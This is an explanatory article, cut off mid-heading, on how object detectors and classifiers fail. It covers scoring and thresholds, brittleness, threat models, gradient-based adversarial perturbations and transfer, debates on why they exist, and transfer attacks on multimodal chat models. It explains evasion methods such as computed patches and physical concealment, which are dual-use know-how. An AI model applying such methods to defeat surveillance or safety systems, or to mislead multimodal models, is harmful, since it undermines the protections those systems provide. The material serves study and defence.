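# How computer vision systems fail under adversarial attack, unusual conditions and physical concealment

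## How object recognition works and what makes it brittle

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that identifies and locates objects in images. Cars use it to find pedestrians, surveillance systems to find intruders, and armed forces to find vehicles from the air. Almost all current systems learn the task from example images rather than from rules written by programmers. Many score well on standard tests, but some of these can miss an object that people easily see because it is covered in snow, is lying on its side, or has a printed sheet stuck to it.

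Explaining these failures takes a little machinery, and the easiest way into it is to follow one camera frame through one program.

### One frame through a detector

A detector is a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The detector's input is a grid of numbers. As Birchfield explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), each entry of an ordinary greyscale picture is a brightness between 0, for black, and 255, for white, and a colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. To find a man crossing a road in a modest colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels, a detector therefore has to work from 1,228,800 numbers.

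The model begins with a series of layers. The first slides small grids of weights across the frame and records how strongly each spot matches each grid, and each later layer does the same to the records from the layer before it. Early layers tend to respond to edges and spots of colour, and later ones to something like a wheel or the outline of a head and shoulders. Engineers call these recorded values features, but do not design them. Training sets the weights to pick up whatever helps the model recognise objects in the training images, which may be the wheel or equally the tarmac under it.

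The detector uses the features to make candidate boxes. Two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object of any class, then classify and adjust each region. One-stage designs such as the YOLO family predict boxes and labels together in a single pass. Both designs output a set of K triples (c, b, s), in the notation of *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), where c is an object's class, b its box and s its confidence score. K is not known beforehand, which *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes is part of what makes the task complex. At this stage there are far too many candidates. The one-stage YOLO26 family (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026) can produce 8,400 for one frame.

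The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to a label or a detection. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the YOLO recipe as a product of three terms:

score = P(class | object) × P(object) × IoU

The first term is the probability that the object in the box is, say, a person, given that the box contains an object. The second is the probability that it does contain one. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no overlap. In use there is no true box, so the model has to estimate IoU from the pixels, as it does the two probabilities. If the three values for the man in the road are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, his score is their product, 0.54. That need not mean the detection has a 54 per cent chance of being right. Other detectors compute their scores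 differently, and a score can be far off. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recogniser estimated its success rate at 90 per cent when it was right about 25 per cent of the time.

Two clean-up steps remain. The detector discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) gives 0.5 as a common threshold. Where several boxes sit on the same object, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and drops the ones that overlap it heavily. (YOLO26 also has a mode that learns to output one box per object, skips this step and returns at most 300 detections.) The remaining boxes are the detector's output, each with a position, a label and a score, such as 0.54 for a person or 0.91 for a car.

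A detector can therefore miss a real object, meaning that it doesn't report it, even when the box fits the object well. Anything that lowers the man's score by a tenth, such as dusk or a patterned coat, keeps him out of the report. Someone who wants to evade a detector only has to weaken the evidence of his presence enough to bring his score below the threshold.

A classifier is simpler than a detector. It assigns one label to a whole image, without drawing boxes, and usually has to pick a label even when the image shows nothing on its list. This difference matters when reading research on attacks, much of which began with classifiers. An attacker has to change only one answer to fool a classifier, but fooling a detector means dealing with many boxes at different scales on the same object. For this reason, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from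 the US standards institute NIST, describes detectors as the harder target.

### Learning from labelled images

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), training starts with images that people have labeled with the right answers, and standard vision models use millions of them. The model begins with roughly random weights and makes predictions for a batch of images. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between the predictions and the labels into a single number, and the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. The process then repeats with more batches.

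The loss counts errors only on the training images. Those images, and how often different things appear in them, make up the training distribution. The model gives right answers elsewhere when the features it learned happen to work there too. It also doesn't learn equally from everything in the training set. Jocher and colleagues describe a weakness in how current YOLO models match candidate boxes to marked objects during training. The smallest objects could end up with no match, and so contributed nothing to what the model learned.

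Developers then test the model on images they held back from training. As Lohn points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), they almost always draw these at random from the same collection as the training images, so a good score shows that the model works on similar images. Expecting the same score on a street or over a battlefield assumes that the images there resemble those in the collection. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. A higher camera position, another country's delivery vans or a change of season can be enough to cause one.

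### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Besides missing objects, a detector raises false alarms, in which it reports an object that is not there or mislabels one that is. False alarms lower precision, the share of reports that are correct, while misses lower recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports.

Suppose a set of test frames contains ten people, and a detector returns twelve boxes labelled "person" after removing duplicates. Eight boxes are correct, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.69, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.33. The other four contain a postbox (0.74), a shadow (0.55), a statue (0.38) and a dog (0.27). Two of the ten people have no box.

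| Threshold | Reports | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 73% | 80% |

Every row uses the same model. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 lets it detect four more people, but it also mistakes a postbox, a shadow and a statue for people. It misses the last two people at any threshold. Which row is best depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do, and on how rarely people appear in front of that camera.

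Average precision summarizes the whole ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the sum of the precision values at each correct box on the list, divided by the number of real people, so a person without a box counts as zero. Here it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/6 + 6/7 + 7/9 + 8/11) / 10, or about 0.72. Benchmarks smooth the calculation in slightly different ways. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the YOLO26 developers, Jocher and colleagues, report scores between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 across the model family. These scores look low because COCO averages over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a box must fit. They are also averages over one collection of photographs. A user who sets the threshold at 0.5 cannot work out the miss rate from them, especially in fog.

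### What counts as brittle

A vision system is brittle if its accuracy falls sharply under a change that leaves the object recognisable to people or that should not matter to the task. A fall is sharp if it is large relative to the size of the change. The comparison with people excludes conditions such as fog too thick for anyone to see through. The criterion that the change should not matter to the task covers images that people judge poorly, such as radar returns, and cases where the object is out of sight but the system still has to find it.

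Lohn similarly treats a brittle component as one that works well within certain bounds and breaks readily outside them, but doubts that either half of this description fits neural networks. Within the bounds, the best 2020 classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, misclassified more than one image in a hundred. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the laxest failure rate in aviation standards. To test performance outside the bounds, Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet images in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and covered areas, at ten strengths each, and ran five networks on the results. Performance sometimes fell steeply, but much of the decline was gradual.

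This is good evidence against the idea that the whole system fails as soon as an image is slightly damaged. It is weaker evidence against brittleness as defined here. The experiment did not compare the networks with people, the five networks were several years old, and the damage was not chosen to cause errors. Accuracy that declines gradually under random damage may still collapse under damage chosen for that purpose. There are hints of this in the same data. Many small covered spots reduced every network's accuracy more than one large covered square of about the same total area. The networks also had different weaknesses. Two held up comparatively well when the image got darker or brighter, and another two when it got noisier. It therefore seems better to call a model brittle to a particular change than brittle in general.

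Three neighbouring faults fall outside the definition. A postbox that scores 0.74 as a person, in a street like the streets in the training set, is an ordinary error; there is no change to blame it on. Mud on the lens is a sensor failure, since the evidence never reaches the model and a person with the same frame would do no better. (If the frame is merely grainy, and a person reads it easily while the model fails, that is brittleness again.)

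The third is tampering with the training data, or poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues separate from attacks on a finished model. In the backdoor version, the attacker adds images with a certain mark to the training set and later shows the mark to the camera. An observer can find this impossible to distinguish from brittleness, because in both cases somebody holds up a coloured square and the detector fails to detect him. But the backdoored model is behaving as it was trained to, so the repair has to start with whoever supplied the data.

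### Three sources of failure

Brittle failures have three sources. The first is conditions nobody chose, such as weather, poor light and unfamiliar angles. The second is people evading the system without computation, by hiding, covering things up or moving strangely, guided only by common sense about what the system is likely to recognise. The third is people using a model to calculate the change to an input that will cause the most error. A calculated change is called an adversarial perturbation if it slightly alters the image itself, and an adversarial pattern if it is a design that someone prints, paints or wears in front of a camera. An adversarial pattern confined to a small area is called a patch.

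Lohn treats attacks as a subset of distribution shift, which is technically right, since an image computed for an attack is one more image unlike those in the training set. But Lohn also notes that snow does not change how it falls in response to an algorithm, and one can measure how often it snows. An opponent sees what works and does more of it, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones.

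Computing an adversarial attack takes skill and a model to work with, but simpler attacks can also succeed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) compares the much-studied attack of putting computed stickers on a stop sign with covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down. Knocking the sign down works from every angle and in every light, and takes no machine learning. The limited evidence on real attackers suggests that they also use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. Although the attackers had money at stake, they had cropped, masked and blurred their images rather than using optimisation. The study covers only one product, however, and web pages differ from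 street scenes.

A detector might miss a tank covered in fresh snow. If the snow fell naturally, the miss was caused by a condition nobody chose. If the crew shovelled it on, the miss counts as a result of evasive behaviour, even though the pixels are the same. The division therefore sorts failures by cause, and an analyst who has only the frame may be unable to apply it. If the snow is so deep that people cannot find the tank either, the miss isn't brittleness.

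Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes an exercise in which two US Marines approached a sensor under a cardboard box. They evaded detection without computing anything. The detector's failure seems to be a case of brittleness, though this is less clear from a single still, where no person is visible and a human guard might also see just a box. Once the box moved, a guard would go and look, because the task is to notice people approaching, and a box over the head should not matter to that task.

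A printed patch counts as a computed input because a computer optimised it against a model, even if the man wearing it only downloaded the file. The classification is less clear for someone who tries on twenty loud shirts in front of a shop's camera and keeps the one that works. He relies on the model's output, much as a computed attack does, but he calculates nothing. It seems best to count him as an evader without computation, though the boundary is blurred here.

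### What a threat model states

A claim that a detector resists attack is incomplete without a description of the attacker. Security researchers provide this description in a threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls an attacker untargeted if any mistake by the system would serve their purpose, and targeted if they need a particular one. A burglar who wants a detector to miss him is untargeted, because he doesn't care whether it reports a dog or nothing. A saboteur who wants a stop sign to be read as a speed limit sign is targeted.

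An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, where he knows its internals, to black-box, where he knows little or nothing about them. Vassilev and colleagues consider full knowledge a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test for the worst case. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the internals may be able to submit images to the model and read back the scores, or only the labels. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries, which is practical against an online service but difficult in person at a guarded gate. He might instead compute his attack on a substitute model at home and count on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one model also works against another.

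As for permitted changes, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases, from the strictest to the loosest:

- The altered image must be indistinguishable from an original that the attacker did not choose.
- The alteration may be obvious but must preserve the content, as when a pirate crops a boxing match that viewers still want to watch.
- The attacker may present anything that looks unsuspicious to a human observer.
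- The attacker may present anything that carries a certain payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- There are no limits, as for a thief alone with a stolen phone and its face lock.

They looked for a real product or system where an attacker would have to meet the strictest condition and found no compelling example. Yet nearly every defence paper they surveyed allowed the attacker only a bounded, usually small, change to a given image. The man under the box would fall outside those papers. He wants the system to miss him, knows nothing about the model, can influence it only from the ground in front of the sensor, and may change whatever he likes as long as he can still walk.

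Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and retrain. Defending is harder when the model must be finalised first, because it then has to withstand methods the defender has not yet seen. Most of the defence papers assume this harder order, which is also roughly the situation of a camera between yearly software updates.

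## Adversarial perturbations of digital images

Most defence papers assume small, bounded changes to an image, which suit an attacker who can edit a digital image before a model receives it. This attacker controls every pixel exactly, because no printer, camera or weather alters the image after the edit. The setting is also simple enough to analyse mathematically, and most of what researchers know about why computed attacks work comes from studying it.

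### Spending a pixel budget

During training, the algorithm keeps the images fixed and shifts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and shifts the pixels to raise it. Let x be the image, written as a list of n pixel values, y its correct label and J(x, y) the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

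Epsilon (ε) is the most that any pixel may change. Some papers give it in brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255 and others as a fraction of that range, so ε = 8 in one paper is about 0.03 in another. The limit is a crude proxy for the requirement that the picture look the same to people. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 steps is hard to notice, but speckle of the same strength across a clear sky may be obvious.

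An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss, a list g with one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training relies on the same kind of calculation for the weights, so it is cheap. For small changes the loss follows nearly a straight line:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each added term contains only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where gᵢ is positive he brightens the pixel by the full ε, and where it is negative he darkens it by ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|, the largest value the limit allows. The whole attack fits on one line:

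x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method. The formula uses only the sign of gᵢ, so a pixel that barely matters shifts by the same amount as one that matters greatly. This is because the limit applies to each pixel separately, and leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another.

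In a linear model, such small shifts can add up to a large effect. Suppose the model computes its score for "person" by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1.0. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual S-shaped logistic function, a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 reduces the probability of a person from 62 per cent to 38 per cent.

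Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model's accuracy can therefore decline gradually under random noise but collapse under a computed perturbation no stronger than the noise. The attack's effect also grows with the number of pixels, so with 40,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the attacker's same invisible shift moves the score by 4.0.

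Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. The change is noticeable, but people can still read the digits easily because the ink is nearly black and the paper nearly white.

A deep network is not linear, and its gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image. The remedy is to take smaller steps of size α and compute the gradient afresh after each:

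xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation sets it back to that limit. Repeating gradient steps with this clipping is called projected gradient descent, which *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes as a multi-step variant of the fast gradient sign method. "Projected" refers to the clipping, and "descent" is used because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), point out that the one-step method was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change, and that repeating it gives better results. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), use the same attack in adversarial training, a defence that trains the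 model on attacked images.

### From ostriches to the panda

The first experiments on deep networks posed the problem the other way round. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed the wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1

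Here f is the classifier, l the wrong label and ‖r‖ the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so the researchers used a general-purpose optimiser to find approximate solutions. This worked for every image and network they tried. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labels a series of quite different pictures "ostrich", although the pictures look untouched. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps out of 255.

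This was a surprise because researchers had assumed that a classifier that does well on new photographs would also do well on images almost identical to those it already gets right. The contrast between random and computed changes was starkest for handwritten digits. About half of the digits were still classified correctly after random noise made them hardly readable, but none were after computed changes averaging about 0.06.

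A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published the picture that made the subject famous. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They then altered the photograph with a single fast gradient sign step (ε = 0.007), and GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The two versions look the same to the eye.

An ε of 0.007 is about one brightness step after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this is slightly less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The attacked panda therefore existed only as numbers passed directly to the network. The result is conclusive about the function GoogLeNet computes, but it is not evidence that anyone could carry out the same attack through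 a camera.

Attacks on handwritten digits also produced wrong answers with high scores, as with the gibbon. With ε = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Discarding low-confidence answers would have let nearly all these errors through.

### Chosen labels, queries and transfer

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer changes only the sign and the label in the formula. He computes the gradient of the loss for the target label t and moves the pixels downhill:

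x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for t)

Forcing a model to output a chosen wrong label is usually harder than causing any error. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attacker can use whichever of the 999 wrong labels is closest. The same method works against a detector with a different loss, such as the sum of the "person" scores of all the candidate boxes.

An attacker who cannot access a model's internals cannot compute its gradient directly, but may be able to estimate it by submitting images. He can change one colour value in a pixel slightly, submit the image and see how much the score changes, but repeating this for every value would take over a million queries for even a modest-sized image. Practical methods need far fewer queries because they change many pixels at once, so each reply gives some information about all of them. If the model returns only a label, the attacker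 can start with an image that the model already misclassifies and gradually change it towards the picture he wants, checking that the label stays wrong.

Adversarial images made for one model can also fool another, without any queries to the second. Szegedy and colleagues found this transfer in their first experiments, when they made adversarial digits for each of six models and tested them on the other five. The share that fooled the second model ranged from 2 per cent to 87.1 per cent across pairs of models. Between two small networks of nearly the same design, it was 20.3 per cent in one direction and 6.6 per cent in the other. Slightly stronger random noise fooled neither network, so the size of the perturbations alone did not explain the transfer, but an attacker could not have relied on it.

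Perturbations transfer far more often between closely related models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks of the same design from different random starting points and had them classify digits jointly. The group misclassified 87.9 per cent of digits when the perturbations were computed against a single member, compared with 91.1 per cent when they were computed against all twelve.

The usual way to improve transfer to an unfamiliar model is to attack several known models at once, since a change that fools them all is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations against ten ImageNet networks and tested them on two others. The perturbations succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the class of image and the experimental condition. When the same perturbations were added upside down, fewer than 1.5 per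 cent of predictions changed, so the effect depended on the fit between perturbation and image rather than on disturbance alone. At 32 or 40 brightness steps, however, the perturbations were large for this literature.

An attacker may not need to know the image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single perturbations that fool a network on most natural photographs and also work against other networks.

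### Why such perturbations exist

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images as rare pockets scattered among ordinary images and almost impossible to find by chance. This view makes it hard to explain transfer, where an image made to fool one network also fools another, because there is no obvious reason for two separately trained networks to have pockets in the same places.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, but this lets small changes to 10,000 pixels add up to a large change in the output. If so, adversarial images would fill broad regions, and any step that was large enough and roughly followed the gradient would reach one. Networks trained on the same task would learn similar weights and so share these regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues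 traced a network's scores along the direction of attack, they found that the scores changed linearly over long stretches and the wrong labels stayed the same. They also compared a deep network's errors with those of other models. When a purely linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for a strongly nonlinear model and the deep network.

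Taken strictly, the linear account is false. A modern network typically computes a function made of many flat pieces, and the account requires an image and its adversarial copy to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, with more bends along the direction of attack than along a random direction. Repeated steps also work better than a single step, which would not happen on a truly linear model because the first step would already be the best possible. A looser version of the account is compatible with this evidence, since a path with many bends can still climb steadily and the gradient at the start can still point the right way, as the success of the one-step attack suggests it often does. But the looser version does not explain why the slope is so steep in directions that mean nothing to people.

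Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the training images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. In a two-class example, y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over all images is positive. A useful feature is robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust if it does not.

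Suppose one feature measures ear shape and another a faint pattern in the fur, and both average +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. Each then has a usefulness of 0.5. If the permitted change can move the ear feature by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.4. If it can move the fur feature by 2, that feature's usefulness falls to −1.5, and it now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training favours both features equally because it measures loss only on unaltered images, where they are equally useful.

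To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose another class such as "cat", perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

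In one version they drew the new label at random. In the other they moved each class to a fixed wrong one, so that every dog became a cat. A classifier that learned from visible shapes in this second version would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
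|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classifiers had evidently learned something from the perturbations that also helps them recognise real dogs and cats.

The account also explains transfer, because if the useful but fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained models will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a set of images that looked mislabelled and had been made using one network. The designs that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial images.

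*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces several replies that the online journal *Distill* published that August. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In the version with random labels, such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy. This weakens the most impressive figures in the table but affects the bottom row much less, because there a classifier that used the visible content of each picture would learn the wrong answers and lose accuracy.

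Goh's other reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), shows that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even if the fragile part of it carries no information. Adding a useless, easily disturbed feature to a perfectly robust one produces such a feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but answer that their experiment rules it out, because a classifier trained on such combinations would have failed on ordinary photographs.

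Nakkiran (2019) objected in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructing perturbations that fool one classifier but do not transfer to others. Models trained on images with these perturbations, mislabelled as in the earlier experiment, learned nothing useful. So at least some adversarial images exploit quirks of a single model rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had said that their results did not rule this out. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that a useful non-robust feature may exist in the data even if some models do not learn it, perhaps because only certain designs can.

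Both kinds of adversarial image exist, but nobody has established in what proportion. An attacker with white-box access can use either. An attacker who relies on transfer has to exploit something the two models have in common, and the features account has better evidence for that case, though it is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are generally useful, because the experiments extract them from models trained on labelled images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), as its title indicates, makes a claim about the networks rather than about any collection of photographs.

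### Whether people respond to them

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to people. If that were strictly true, a perturbation that pushes a network from "dog" towards "cat" should have no effect on people, or at most bother them as noise would.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. Each person saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some photographs carried a perturbation of 32 brightness steps that made networks more likely to choose the other animal. Others carried the same perturbation upside down, to control for the loss of image quality. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*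 (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again as the first in its series, and puts the rise in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

In another condition, neither button was correct. For example, the experimenters might perturb a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog". People chose the targeted animal more often than chance. Blurring does not easily explain this result, because it would not favour dogs over cats.

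A perturbation of 32 steps is visible, however, and people usually look at photographs for longer than a fifteenth of a second. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps. In each of three further experiments, about 390 people saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In the strictest design, both versions of a photograph of, for example, an omelette were perturbed, one towards a cat and the other towards a different animal or object. Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like the alternative. They tended to choose the version that the networks would have chosen, and their choice changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the cleaner version.

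The effect is very small. Averaged over all strengths of perturbation, people agreed with the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the omelette design, people chose between two altered copies of a picture of an omelette, and with a perturbation of 2 steps they agreed with the networks 52 per cent of the time. A neural network that had played no part in making the images agreed 85.3 per cent of the time. When Veerabadran and colleagues instead asked people what a single perturbed picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

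Two earlier studies of cruder images reached opposite conclusions. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered. When they controlled for these choices, agreement fell to near chance. They suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues. Veerabadran and colleagues' design partly addresses this concern, because both copies come from one photograph and differ only in faint perturbations. But people could still be picking up a trace of something cat-like in the perturbation itself.

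People may be able to pick up something meaningful in adversarial perturbations. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the average of the perturbations from many networks begins to show recognisable shapes, in one case that of a frog. Describing the perturbations as "incomprehensible to people" therefore seems too strong. But a bias of two percentage points does not make human vision brittle in any useful sense, and these perturbations pose little threat to a guard watching a monitor.

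### Attacks on multimodal models

Much recent work concerns multimodal models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. Digital attacks on these models are realistic because anyone can edit a photograph before uploading it to a chatbot. Companies keep the internals of commercial models secret, so attackers usually compute the perturbation on openly available models and rely on it transferring to the commercial ones.

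Reported success rates vary widely. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its subtitle a success rate of more than 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same method, under the name M-Attack, as a comparison and reports much lower averages over four open models: 14.1 per cent when the attacker wanted a particular false description, and 42.6 per cent when any wrong description would do. A later method, FOA-Attack, scored slightly higher, at 15.4 and 45.0 per cent. When any wrong description would do, FOA-Attack's success rate ranged from 22 per cent on the most resistant of the four models to 77 per cent on the least resistant.

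These figures are for different models, so they don't contradict the claim of 90 per cent, but they make it hard to treat that claim as a general property of the attack. Success rates also depend on how success is judged. A chatbot's description of a street scene can be partly right, unlike a classifier's label. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* compares the model's reply to the attacked image with its reply to the image the attacker is imitating, and counts a success when their similarity passes a set threshold. Two replies that both mention a man and a bicycle may pass a lenient threshold, and a stricter one would lower the success rate without any change to the images. The paper also applies this measure to the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0.

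*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses a simpler test. The experimenters computed their attacks on ALBEF, an older open model that links pictures with captions. They then showed each target model 5,000 altered pairs of picture and caption and asked whether the two matched. Three earlier attacks succeeded in 50 to 67 per cent of cases on two versions of Qwen2.5-VL and in 90 to 91 per cent on LLaVA-Mistral-7B. The paper's new attack, SimVLA, had a higher success rate than all three.

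Since the attackers changed the caption along with the picture, these rates do not measure the effect of pixel changes alone. Three attacks whose rates differ by up to 16 points on Qwen are within a point of each other on LLaVA, perhaps because LLaVA tends to answer that a picture and a caption do not match. Wrongly judging whether a caption matches is also a much smaller failure than describing a street with a man in it as empty.

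In the same study, the small GPT-5 models resisted attack better than the small GPT-4.1 models. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but on only 1,000 pairs because of the cost. Newer models may be more robust, or they may just resemble the old substitute model less, in which case a better substitute would restore the attacker's advantage. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It attributes the weak transfer of earlier attacks to their targeting only the substitute model's final layer, which makes them fit that model too closely. A low success rate for an older attack is therefore poor evidence that a model will withstand newer ones.

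## Unusual viewpoints and poses

Attacks on digital images work by controlling every pixel. Turning an object around also changes most of the pixels that show it, and requires no computation. Most people recognise a van lying on its roof or a chair seen from above, but a model trained on ordinary photographs of vans and chairs may fail to.

### Why a turned object can be new to a model

An object shifted sideways in the frame is easy to recognize because each layer applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so a wheel produces much the same output on the left as on the right. The design has no equivalent for rotation. Rotating a picture in its own plane, like a photograph on a table, only moves the original brightness values to new places, and a developer can prepare a model for this by rotating the training images too.

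Rotation in depth is harder. When a bus tips over to show its underside, the windscreen and headlights disappear and the axles appear. Rearranging the pixels in the front view cannot produce the underside, so the model must have learned what the undersides of buses look like, or enough about vehicles in general to recognise the bus without that knowledge.

People mostly photograph buses from the pavement, with the wheels on the ground, so an overturned bus is a distribution shift even for a model trained on thousands of buses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier comparison of 37 networks by Abbas and Deny. Networks trained on photographs rotated within the image plane coped well with that kind of rotation but still had trouble with rotation in depth. The networks did worst when an object was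 90 degrees from its usual pose.

### Searching for poses that cause errors

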